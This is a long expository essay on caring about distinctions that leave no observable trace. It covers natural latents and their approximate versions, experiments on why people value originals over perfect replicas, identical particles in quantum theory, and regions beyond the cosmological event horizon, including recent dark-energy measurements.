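*Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation for the software package dit, explains the second measure as a game. Each player sees one variable and, without communicating, has to write down the same symbol as the others, while making the symbols as informative as possible. Two players with perfect certificates can both write down what they read, and they share 1 bit. If the certificates disagree even 1% of the time, this strategy sometimes fails. The players can be sure of matching only if they write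 a symbol agreed in advance, regardless of what they read, which shares 0 bits. Each certificate still provides about 0.92 bits of information about the other, so the exact measure misses almost everything they have in common. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that the theory has to be approximate, with an error term for each condition.

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy much better than errors in the agents' agreement about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a million-bit channel. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each assigns a probability of about $2^{-50}$ to the other's view. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural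 latent contains a million bits, while the second agent's is empty.

This isn't obviously a flaw. One commenter compares it to a short paper that reports a decisive experiment, which can rightly change how researchers divide up their subject. But it does mean that closeness between two models, measured this way, is not enough for translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, which works with the lengths of computer programs, handles approximate agreement better.

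### Looser conditions

One could try to let more variables in by relaxing redundancy. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) discusses a "stochastic" version, in which neither observable has to determine the latent, but once you know either one, the other must add nothing about the latent. A reader gives the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up, and skin that gets goose bumps, depending on the temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the exact temperature.

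Unrecorded provenance passes this looser test, but so would the result of an unrelated coin toss. Adding independent random noise to any natural latent produces another stochastic natural latent, and a bit that nothing records is independent random noise relative to the observables.

Researchers on this problem have mostly tried to replace stochastic latents with deterministic ones, which are functions of the data. The 2025 proof that this is always possible contained a fatal error. David Lorell announced a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked by computer, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). It shows that for any stochastic latent over two finite observables, there is a deterministic one whose total error is at most 1771 times the stochastic latent's total error. Further work soon reduced this constant to 96 and showed that it can't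 be lower than about 1.95. Even 96 is large for a single bit like $V$, because the bound falls below one bit only when the stochastic errors total less than about 0.01 bits. Whatever the constant, the deterministic latent is a function of the observables, so it never contains an unrecorded $V$.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation comes closer to helping the collector. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. A condensation sorts latents by the observables they help to explain, so one latent may belong to both certificates and another only to the first. The latents that belong to an observable must together reproduce it exactly, and the model should use as little information as possible. If two agents' models both meet these requirements perfectly, then for each observable,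 the latents that belong to it in one model determine those that belong to it in the other.

A single accurate certificate is now enough, because each agent's latents have to reproduce the certificate's text. But Bob must meet a much stricter standard than mediation. The latents still exclude provenance that nothing records, because in a perfect condensation each latent has to be a function of any one of the observables it helps to explain.

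### When the guarantee fails

Wentworth and Lorell agreed with a reader of their post that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine even approximately. Quantum theory may help in some cases, because an object's surroundings often carry many redundant records of it that no one has thought to read. Observers with different instruments would also find different variables redundant.

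Even a redundant variable can be hard to use. In a reply to *The Plan 2025 Update*, a progress report on the wider research programme, one critic argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind and will probably be less natural for an AI. The theorem doesn't really answer this, because it guarantees only that a function from Bob's latents to Alice's exists, and that function may be too complicated for anyone to find. The same critic thought the theory too simple because it generalises about concepts too quickly from a few examples.

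If $V$ fails the redundancy condition, Alice is no longer guaranteed that every possible Bob has a latent from which she can recover it. She can still care about $V$ and keep it in her own model. Bob may represent it too, as he would if he modeled the painting's complete history. If nothing observable depends on $V$, Bob can add it to any set of latents without changing his predictions, and the latents will mediate as well as they did before.

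Alice would still have to identify the right variable in Bob's model. Suppose it contains an unrecorded bit $W$. The two agents' agreement about the data doesn't determine whether $W$ is the same bit as $V$ or, if it is, which of its values means "original", because swapping the two values would change none of Bob's predictions. The proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming a joint distribution over both agents' latents, which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* concedes some readers may find philosophically suspect. The data connect the two agents' versions of a redundant variable, but an unrecorded variable needs some other connection. If both models also cover the day of the swap, when anyone in the room could see which painting was which, Alice could use what each model implies about that day to match $V$ with $W$.

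## Originals and perfect replicas

The collector in the earlier examples gave the original painting a value of 10 and a perfect replica a value of 2. Experiments show that many people also value originals more than replicas, some from about the age of three. It is harder to tell what they value in the original. The answer matters because people who learn more about the world may keep a preference based on a real difference but lose one based on an imaginary difference.

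### Children and the copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a machine that seemed to copy objects. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas. Significant Objects (2010), quoting the journalist Jonah Lehrer, puts the sample at 43 children aged three to six. When the machine "copied" a toy called a stretchy man, the children chose the duplicate 62% of the time.

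Many of the children had also brought something from home. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) reports that children who brought an ordinary toy tended to choose its duplicate, presumably because it was new and exciting. Children who brought an attachment object, such as the blanket they slept with, strongly preferred the original, and some wouldn't let it go into the machine at all. Sources disagree on how many refused. Significant Objects says four children, the University of Bristol says a quarter, and Gelman and Echelbarger say most of those with attachment objects. Four would be a quarter if about sixteen children had brought such an object, but neither figure is consistent with "most".

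In a further study, Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine. They told some six-year-olds that it was special because it was made of a precious metal, and others that it had once belonged to the Queen. Children told about the metal thought a duplicate was worth as much as the original, while those told about the Queen thought the original was worth more. The first group is a useful control, because if these children had cared about getting the very same object for its own sake, they should have preferred the original too.

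Young children also seem to expect an object's past to leave a mark. Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment in which a researcher put two identical discs on a turntable, told the child that one was theirs, and pretended to mark it underneath with a pencil. The researcher then covered the discs and spun the turntable. When asked to find their disc, children as young as three searched for the pencil mark, even when there wasn't one. Children of that age also prefer their own worn-out toy to a new version but think the researcher would prefer the new one, so they apparently don't believe the old toy is better for everybody.

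This interest in an object's past doesn't seem to be a confusion that children outgrow. Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, studied children aged 5 to 11 and found that older children gave more weight to who had owned an object and whether the owner had touched it. Touch mattered mainly when the owner was famous for being bad. The children valued a famously good owner's objects about the same whether or not the owner had worn them.

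### What adults value in an original

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments to test two explanations of why adults value originals. One is that people value an original as the product of a unique creative act (performance). The other is that they believe something of the artist passes into the object through physical contact (contagion).

*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of the experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they gave the paintings similar values. The others read that the second artist had copied the first, and they gave the copy an especially low value and the first painting an especially high one. Contact with an artist can't explain this result, because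 an artist had painted each picture by hand in both versions.

In the other experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. The sculpture was worth much more to them if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of using machinery. Working by hand made far less difference to the value of the furniture. It also added much more to the sculpture's value when the sculptor had made only one than when there were 100.

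In *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (2014), Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith asked instead whether a duplicate counts as the same object. In the first study, as described in Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, 37 undergraduates read about a student who made either an artwork or a tool. Someone then made an exact duplicate, and the original was destroyed. The undergraduates were less willing to accept the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool. They were more willing to accept a duplicate artwork if the artist had made it himself.

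In the second study, 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*. Mould damaged the painting, so the gallery hired another artist to duplicate it and destroyed the original. The researchers varied whether the first artist had painted *Dawn* with his own hands, whether the design was his own, and whether he was proud of it. People who read that he had painted it himself were more likely to deny that the duplicate was *Dawn*, and one explained, "It is a copy, it has no soul." Whether he had painted it himself was the only one of the three factors that had a strong effect.

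In all of these experiments, the researchers made up the story of how the objects were made or copied. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, instead questioned 286 visitors at an exhibition of real tapestries by Grayson Perry. Perry had designed the images on a computer, and a firm in Flanders had woven eight identical copies of each by machine. Some visitors were supposed to learn this before rating the tapestries and others afterwards, but people leafed back and forth through the questionnaire, so the researchers looked at correlations instead. Visitors who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's essence rated their artistic quality higher. How rare or unique visitors thought the tapestries were had no detectable effect on the ratings, although it did in an online version with 199 people. The correlation is weak evidence that belief in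 an essence causes higher ratings, since people who love a tapestry may just be more willing to agree with grand statements about it.

*Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest comparison between kinds of objects. The researchers asked about 240 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a perfect duplicating machine. Each person estimated what one object and its duplicate were worth, and said how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

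| Object | US: original | US: duplicate | India: original | India: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans deducted about 50 points for the duplicate sweater. Indians deducted 11, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The two groups deducted almost the same amount for the duplicate moon rock, 31 and 32 points.

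Gjersoe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 609 people. The sweater now belonged to each respondent's favourite living celebrity, every original was worth $10,000, and the researchers asked only about monetary value. Indians now valued the original sweater significantly more than its duplicate, but the gaps for the sweater and the painting were again larger among Americans. The gaps for the bone and the rock did not differ between the countries. The researchers propose that people in more individualistic cultures put more value on a connection to a particular person. The bone and the rock tell us more about what originals offer, because nobody famous made or owned them, yet people in both countries wanted the ones that really came from a dinosaur and from the Moon.

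Price estimates are an imperfect measure of what people care about, because they may only reflect what others would pay. Adler (2023) argues that the "norm of authenticity" on which the art market depends is artificial and often arbitrary, a fiction everyone has agreed to. People do quote higher prices for authentic objects, but in studies that Gelman and Echelbarger review, they also said they would rather own and touch them, and they valued a celebrity's possession less if it had been sterilized. Gelman and Echelbarger think a purely economic judgement would have ignored the sterilizing. That seems too strong, since a dealer who expected buyers to mind would also lower the price.

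### Labels and believed origin

AI image generators make it easy to change what people believe about an artwork's origin without changing the artwork. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where does the bias begin?* with 94 AI-generated paintings that people in a pretest could not reliably pick out when each appeared beside a human-made painting. The pretest was worthwhile because, as *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* notes, observers in earlier research could detect AI images more often than chance.

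In the first experiment, 65 people saw pairs of paintings, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-generated. All the paintings were AI-generated, and each appeared equally often under either label. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the paintings 5.29 on average when they were labelled as human-made and 4.87 when they were labelled as AI-generated.

A second experiment with 126 students varied how much time they had to think. Some saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and the AI label lowered their ratings by 0.11 points. Others looked for at least five seconds and considered what the painting might mean, and the label lowered their ratings by 0.45 points. In a third experiment, a neutral description of about 30 words beside each painting reduced the difference in ratings between the labels. People may therefore prefer human work partly because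 they expect it to have a meaning. Wang and colleagues add that people can object to AI art without misunderstanding a picture, for ethical reasons such as the loss of artists' jobs.

Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated". According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), ratings fall even among people who say they can't tell the works apart, and they also fall when people learn that AI made an image they have already rated. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, tested labels on short videos with 618 people. People thought less effort had gone into a video with the AI label, but a "human-made" label made no difference compared with no label, probably because viewers assume a person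 made a video unless they learn otherwise.

In a blind listening experiment, *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* found that people gave the highest ratings to music they believed a human had composed. Because the music was unlabeled, it is hard to tell whether that belief raised their ratings or whether they assumed that a human had composed whatever they liked.

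People can observe a label, so these studies show that people value an object according to the origin they believe it has, not that anyone can detect its origin. The viewers in Wang and colleagues' experiments valued a history that the paintings did not have. If a distinction makes no difference to what someone can predict about their future observations, no label they could still read can be correlated with it.

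The duplicating-machine experiments are closer to the problem because respondents evaluate two possible situations, as a utility function does. But respondents still know which object is the original, so they may object to knowing that they own a copy rather than to owning one.

Bertamini and Blakemore (2019), in *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*, asked 246 people to imagine travelling to see a painting they loved and finding that they could see it only in a mirror, on a live monitor or as a perfect reproduction. About half would not consider the reproduction at all. The researchers then asked people to suppose that they couldn't tell the difference and believed they were looking at the original. A third (33.4%) said the experience would be the same, 21.1% said it would be worthless, and the rest said it would be somewhat diminished. It is unclear what the last two groups meant, since nothing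 they could notice had changed. They may care about something besides the experience, or they may have found it difficult to imagine being deceived while knowing that they were. A more direct way to test whether people care about something besides the experience would be to ask how much they would pay to prevent a swap they would never find out about.

### Goodman and Currie on perfect copies

Philosophers have mostly asked whether an undetectable difference can be an aesthetic one. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that it can. If someone can't tell an original from a forgery by looking but knows which is which, that knowledge is evidence that they may be able to learn to see a difference, and it gives them a reason to look at the two pictures differently now. Goodman's example was Han van Meegeren, whose forgeries passed for Vermeers until he was exposed. Once people could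 compare the forgeries as a group, they could easily tell them from real Vermeers.

Goodman's argument gives a good reason to care about provenance in practice, because nobody can be sure that a forgery is perfect. The distinction between a Vermeer and a van Meegeren was never predictively idle, since the right comparison could reveal it. But the argument doesn't support preferring an original to a replica that no test could ever distinguish from it, because there is no difference to learn to see.

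Gregory Currie took the opposite view. Bertamini and Blakemore report his transferability thesis, which holds that an original and a copy of a painting differ aesthetically only if people can perceive a difference between them. Currie still thought history mattered to art, and Liao and colleagues cite him for the idea that one work may be better than another because it was a greater achievement. His two views are compatible if people can appreciate the same achievement through a perfect copy as through the original. A collector could accept all of this, agree that the replica is just as good to look at, and still want the painting that Vermeer painted.

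### What the preference could be for

A preference for the original over a perfect replica could be for any of four things.

| What a person might value | What the replica lacks | Could the replica gain it later? |
|---|---|---|
| A transferred essence | Something that passed from the artist into the object | Only from the artist |
| A causal history | Having come from the artist's hand | No |
| Bare numerical identity | Being that particular object, whatever its properties or past | No |
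| A relationship | The years a particular person has spent with the original | Yes, by spending years with its owner |

The experiments provide some evidence for essence, history and relationships. The effect of sterilizing a sweater is the best evidence for essence, because washing it does not change who wore it. The moon rock and the two paintings of the bridge suggest that history matters, and the blankets and worn-out toys suggest that relationships do. There is little sign that people value identity by itself, and the children who treated the silver goblet and its duplicate as equals apparently did not.

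Suppose a thief secretly replaces the collector's painting with a perfect replica. All four views count this as a loss, so the example mainly distinguishes them from the view that only the experience of looking matters. They differ over who has lost something. Only the owner has if the relationship to the painting matters, but if its history matters, a stranger who cares about Vermeer could also regret that the real painting is now in a thief's attic.

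Suppose that everyone, including the thief, forgets the swap. The object that Vermeer painted is still the one in the attic, and the essence, if there is one, is there too. But after thirty years the owner also has a long relationship with the replica, and might not want to exchange it even if someone could tell them the truth. Similarly, a parenting website quoted by Gelman and Echelbarger recommends buying an identical spare for a child's favourite toy and switching the two from time to time. If the child never notices, both toys have been loved for years, and it seems odd to insist that only one of them is the real favourite.

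The last test replaces a loved person with a perfect duplicate who has all the same memories. Unlike a painting, the original person has interests of their own, so if the replacement involves killing them, that is a terrible loss even if their partner never finds out. To set this aside, suppose the original is living happily somewhere else and the duplicate sincerely believes nothing has happened. Many people would still mind. The duplicate remembers nursing their partner through an illness but didn't do it, so the partner's gratitude goes to the wrong person. This objection is about the past, so it would remain even if the partner built a new relationship with the duplicate.

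Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of the links of memory, intention and character that join a person to their later self. Parfit's most useful case here is fission, in which one person divides into two people who are equally continuous with the original. Both have the same claim to the shared past, but they can't both be numerically identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. Someone who values the shared history has reason to welcome either of them home. Valuing bare identity instead means having to hope that the right one has come home, although nothing in the past or present makes either of them the right one.

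Studies of how people judge such cases have produced mixed results. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) describes an experiment about an imagined machine that copies a man named Derek and beams the copies to two planets, where one hugs his mother and the other his wife. Seventy percent of participants said that Derek had hugged both. In De Freitas and Rips's own experiments, however, most people picked only one candidate as the continuing person whenever there was a reason to favour one. Participants also became less willing to say "both" once they understood the practical consequences, such as two people having claims on one spouse. Children may already treat minds as harder to copy than bodies. Scientific American reports a study in which five- and six-year-olds saw a machine apparently duplicate a hamster. Most thought the second hamster had the first one's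 broken tooth, but about half thought it did not have the first one's memories. These results show that people tend to think of a person as one individual, but not whether they are right to value that apart from the history and the relationship.

### The debunking argument

If people prefer originals because they think an essence is inside them, perhaps they should stop. The argument can be set out in four steps:

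1. People prefer an original to a perfect replica because they believe that it contains an essence.
2. No such essence exists.
3. Someone who discovers that a preference rests on a false belief has no reason to keep it.
4. So people have no reason to prefer originals, and a world model that merges an original with its perfect replica leaves out nothing they have reason to want.

The second premise is the most likely to be true. A canvas may well contain a few of the artist's skin cells, but a perfect replica would contain matching cells, and no other known process transfers part of a person into a painting.

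The third premise holds only if the preference rests entirely on the false belief. Someone may start listening to Mozart because they think it will make them more intelligent, discover that it won't, and go on listening because they have come to love the music. To find out whether the preference for originals would also persist without the false belief, one would have to convince people that nothing passes from the artist to the canvas and then ask them again which painting they prefer.

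The evidence fits the first premise least well. Belief in contagion seems to explain part of the preference, as the studies of sterilizing and of *Dawn* suggest, but it doesn't explain why a painting is worth less when the artist copied the scene from someone else, or why people want a real dinosaur bone. The measurements are also ambiguous, because a visitor who agrees that a tapestry "contains the true essence of Grayson Perry" may mean only that it is typical of him.

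The main reply to the argument is that an object's history is real even if its essence is not. Gelman and Echelbarger give the example of a plain white bag that Neil Armstrong used on the Apollo 11 mission and that his widow later found in a closet. A person who treasures the bag because it went to the Moon is not mistaken about it. Gelman and Echelbarger also distinguish essence from history, because people think of an essence as inborn and common to a whole category, such as wolves, while an individual object acquires its history. Liao and colleagues cite the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who defends caring about touch itself, so even an interest in contact may not depend on magical thinking.

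A defender of the debunking argument could answer that people care about an object's history only because they take it as a sign of the object's essence. If so, people with stronger beliefs about contagion should care more about originals that someone famous has touched. But Indians put a smaller premium on the original sweater and painting than Americans did, even though Gjersoe and colleagues cite other research in which concerns about contamination were, if anything, stronger among Indians. This evidence goes against the revised argument, but it is far from decisive because it combines separate studies of different people.

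None of this proves that anyone ought to care about provenance. Someone who stops believing in essences may lose interest in an object's history, and for them the debunking argument has worked. The collector who valued the original at 10 and the replica at 2 might reduce the gap after thinking it through. But the argument gives the collector no reason to reduce it to zero if they valued the original partly because a particular person painted it.

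### Identical particles

Physics raises a separate difficulty for bare identity. It is tempting to think that an original and its replica differ because they consist of different atoms, "these" and "those". In quantum theory, particles of the same kind have no individual tags that could make this a physical difference. If $\psi(x_1, x_2)$ describes two such particles, exchanging them gives

$$\psi(x_2, x_1) = \pm\,\psi(x_1, x_2),$$

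with a plus sign for particles such as photons and a minus sign for particles such as electrons. Probabilities depend on $|\psi|^2$, so the sign has no effect on them, and both expressions describe the same state.

The absence of tags has consequences that physicists can measure. Suppose two identical photons reach a half-silvered mirror at the same moment from opposite sides. Each has an amplitude of $1/\sqrt{2}$ for passing through and $i/\sqrt{2}$ for being reflected, where an amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability. The photons leave on different sides if both pass through or if both are reflected. If something distinguished them, such as their colours, these would be two different outcomes, and their probabilities would add up to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. For identical photons they are the same outcome, so the amplitudes add before anyone squares them:

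$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{i}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0.$$

The photons therefore always leave on the same side. Hong, Ou and Mandel observed this effect in 1987. A physical tag that distinguished the two photons would have destroyed it.

This doesn't quite refute bare identity. One can still suppose that particles have identities that play no part in the quantum state, and on David Bohm's interpretation of quantum theory each particle follows its own continuous path. But if we exchanged every particle in the original painting with its counterpart in a perfect replica in the next room, the theory would describe the same state before and after. A person who minds the exchange therefore has to mind something that the theory leaves out.

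Two histories can differ even if the paintings have no tags. Suppose porters swap the paintings between the two rooms without leaving a trace, if that is possible at all. The rooms end up in the same state as if nobody had moved anything, but the history is different because there were paintings in the corridor at noon. Unlike the photons at the mirror, the paintings also stay well apart, so a continuous path leads from Vermeer's easel to exactly one of the two rooms. A utility function can distinguish the two cases if it is defined on whole histories, but not if it is defined only on present states.

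## Regions beyond the cosmological event horizon

Nobody has ever had data about what is happening now in a galaxy 20 billion light years away, and if cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, nobody on Earth ever will. Someone who hopes that life is flourishing there cares about a difference that has no effect on what anyone on Earth will observe. This assumes that the acceleration will last, which cosmologists disagree about, and that statements about such a place mean anything, which verificationists deny because they tie meaning to possible observation.

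### How far light can still travel

Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with a scale factor $a(t)$, which is 1 today and was 1/2 when galaxies were half as far apart. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which stays roughly constant for two galaxies that move apart only because space expands. In a short time $dt$, light covers a distance $c\,dt$, or a comoving distance $c\,dt/a(t)$, so it passes fewer galaxies per year as space expands.

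Adding up these steps from the Big Bang until now gives the particle horizon, the distance to the farthest matter whose light could have reached us. Adding them up from now until the end of time gives the event horizon. As an ordinary distance at time $t$, it is

$$R_e(t) = a(t)\int_t^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt'}{a(t')}.$$

If the integral is finite, light that leaves now from any place farther away than its value will never reach us. The same integral gives how far a signal sent from Earth today can reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, therefore calls the region inside the event horizon the affectable universe. He calculated its size, and that of several related regions, for the standard cosmological model, in which the density of dark energy (the unknown cause of the acceleration) is constant.

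| Region around Earth | Radius today, in billions of light years |
|---|---|
| Places we could reach and return from at the speed of light | 8.2 |
| Places we can still affect, and whose current events could become visible from here (event horizon) | 16.5 |
| Places whose current events a traveller from here could see | 33.0 |
| Places whose early state could be visible now (particle horizon) | 46.4 |
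| Places whose early state could ever be visible from here | 62.9 |
| Places of which a traveller could ever see anything | 79.4 |

Less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within our reach. Davis (2025) points out in *The Expanding Universe* that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Space Telescope's deep photographs have already crossed the event horizon. We see them by light that left before they crossed. If a galaxy is about 31 billion light years away, we can only ever see the first 4.1 billion years of its history, however long we wait, so no observation of ours can reveal differences in what happened there later.

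The two states of the world in the definition of an idle distinction must match in everything else, including the light already on its way to us. Otherwise, learning of a thriving civilization beyond the horizon would affect our predictions, because it would make signs of life in the older light from its galaxy more probable.

The definition also covers every policy, including travelling. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could receive light from events happening now up to 33 billion light years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, the limit would be about 18 billion light years. The idle region therefore begins at 16.5 billion light years only for an observer who does not travel.

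The horizon is easiest to calculate when the expansion rate $H$ is constant. The scale factor then grows as $e^{Ht}$, and

$$R_e = e^{Ht}\int_t^{\infty} c\,e^{-Ht'}\,dt' = \frac{c}{H}.$$

In the standard model, matter thins out until dark energy makes up almost all the energy in the universe, and the expansion rate falls towards a constant. If the rate today is 67.4 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years) and dark energy makes up 68.5% of all energy, that constant is $67.4 \times \sqrt{0.685} = 55.8$ in the same units. Dividing the speed of light by this rate gives the horizon's eventual distance, 5,373 megaparsecs, or about 17.5 billion light years. Ord gets 17.3 billion from slightly different inputs. The horizon is nearer than that today because matter still keeps the expansion rate above the constant.

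Although the horizon is moving slightly farther from us, it encloses fewer and fewer galaxies. About three leave the affectable universe every year, and in roughly 150 billion years only our own small group of galaxies will remain inside.

### Whether the horizon is permanent

In a universe that expands forever, the integral is finite only if the expansion keeps accelerating. If the scale factor $a$ grows as $t^p$, the integral of $1/t^p$ to infinity is finite when $p$ is greater than 1, which means the expansion accelerates, and infinite otherwise. For example, if $a$ grows as $t^2$, the horizon is at the finite distance $ct$. Davis's condition that the expansion must approach at least an exponential rate is therefore stricter than necessary.

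Whether the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating depends on $w$, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A constant density corresponds to $w = -1$. For the acceleration to last, $w$ has to stay below $-1/3$. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, gives the same condition by saying that the dominant form of energy has to thin out more slowly than $1/a^2$, where $a$ is the scale factor of the universe.

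Recent measurements have raised doubts about whether $w$ is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. According to Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, an analysis of its first three years of data, presented in March 2025, suggested that the acceleration is weakening. To test this, cosmologists usually fit the formula

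$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1 - a),$$

in which a cosmological constant has $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$. They combine DESI's results with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and with the brightness of exploding stars called type Ia supernovae.

How strong the evidence against a cosmological constant looks depends on which supernovae are used. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the history for three collections. The figures below are in standard deviations ($\sigma$) from a cosmological constant. If dark energy were constant, a result of $3\sigma$ or more would occur by chance about once in 370 tries.

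| Supernova collection | With DESI's first data release | With its second | After later corrections to the supernova data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Union3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| DES-SN5YR | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The corrections made the three collections agree much better but removed the most striking result. Camilleri and colleagues then merged two of the collections into a sample of 2,884 supernovae. Their best fit has $w_0 = -0.861$ and $w_a = -0.60$, which is $3.3\sigma$ from a cosmological constant. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes the model with changing dark energy for its extra parameters, favours that model only weakly.

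In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the complete Dark Energy Survey data with DESI and microwave background data and found a deviation of $3.0\sigma$. Leaving out one kind of evidence at a time gave results from 2.3 to $3.2\sigma$. Without supernovae the deviation was $2.6\sigma$, so errors in supernova calibration probably can't explain the whole effect.

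Physicists usually want $5\sigma$ before they announce a discovery. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) calls the evidence "a dataset-dependent indication rather than a settled discovery", which seems fair. Experts still disagree. In Schilling's article, Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh is very convinced by DESI's result, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data. A more radical claim from 2025 was that the expansion has already stopped accelerating, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm.

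Even if dark energy is changing, nobody knows how it will behave in future. The formula for the change is a straight line that cosmologists fit to the past, and nothing in physics requires dark energy to follow it. If it does, Camilleri and colleagues' best fit implies that the acceleration will end in about 10 billion years, when the universe is 1.8 times its present size. Dark energy would then fade away and there would be no event horizon.

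In "thawing" models of dark energy, a field that was frozen in the early universe has started to change, and the acceleration of cosmic expansion may be temporary. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because a permanent event horizon conflicts with the way string theory describes particle interactions. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, if its model is right, the data give a 93.8% preference for a future with negative vacuum energy, which may make the universe collapse. A collapse would probably put the horizon farther away but would not remove it, because light would have only a finite time to reach us.

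If the acceleration of cosmic expansion ends and the expansion continues, light from everything happening now will eventually reach us, however faint. The difference between a flourishing galaxy and a ruined one would then affect what can eventually be observed. If an agent gives even a 1% probability to the acceleration ending, the far galaxy's present state slightly affects what the agent expects to see some day, so a model built only to predict has to distinguish the two states. The philosophical problem of caring about unobservable differences arises in full only if the horizon is certain to last.

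### The photon that crosses the horizon

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into a void between superclusters, where it will probably never hit anything. By Ord's figures, a photon sent today will cross our event horizon in about 12 billion years. After that, even a mirror in its path couldn't return it to us. Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't believe the photon vanishes at that moment, because its vanishing would violate conservation of energy and nearly every other law of physics.

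Yudkowsky's argument relies only on the local conservation of energy, which holds at every point and in every interaction. A photon that disappeared in mid-flight would violate this law. The law holds even though, as Davis explains, an expanding universe has no constant total energy. For example, the energy of radiation in a comoving region falls as space expands, while that of a cosmological constant rises.

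Nothing special happens at the horizon, which also supports the view that objects still exist after crossing ours. Every observer is at the centre of a different horizon, and the Earth lies beyond the horizons of observers in sufficiently distant galaxies. If things vanished whenever they crossed any observer's horizon, the Earth might already have vanished. Limiting the effect to our own horizon would require laws of physics that single out our location.

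The astronomer Martin Rees reaches a similar conclusion by small steps in *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology*. Some galaxies are too faint for present telescopes, but no one would say they are outside science. In a decelerating universe, others would become visible only to our remote descendants, and Rees thinks the longer wait makes no difference in principle. The next step is to galaxies that will never become visible. This is persuasive about the galaxies themselves, which are presumably much like those nearer to us. But the last step differs from the others because no observation, even billions of years from now, could contradict a prediction about a galaxy that never appears.

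### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of belief to explain how we may believe in a photon that nobody can detect without accepting every claim about undetectable things. Belief in an *implied invisible* follows from general laws that are well tested elsewhere. The equations that describe light in the laboratory imply that the photon keeps going, so anyone who accepts them needs no separate belief about the photon. Belief in an *additional invisible* goes beyond what the laws imply. An example is believing, for no particular reason, that the photon hit a speck of dust in the void. Yudkowsky recommends leaving the probability of such events where it was before.

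Yudkowsky argues that Occam's razor should count laws, not things, so it doesn't favor the view that photons vanish at the horizon, even though that view avoids positing a huge region beyond it. In Solomonoff induction, hypotheses are computer programs that could generate the data, and a program of $n$ bits gets a prior weight of about $2^{-n}$, however much memory it uses while running. A program that can simulate one galaxy can simulate billions with almost the same code, so including the far region adds very little to the program's length.

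Suppose the original laws are supplemented with a rule that deletes whatever crosses our horizon. If the rule takes only 20 bits to write down, the new hypothesis has a prior probability about a million times lower than that of the original laws. Both give the same probability to everything we will ever observe, so no evidence can change that ratio.

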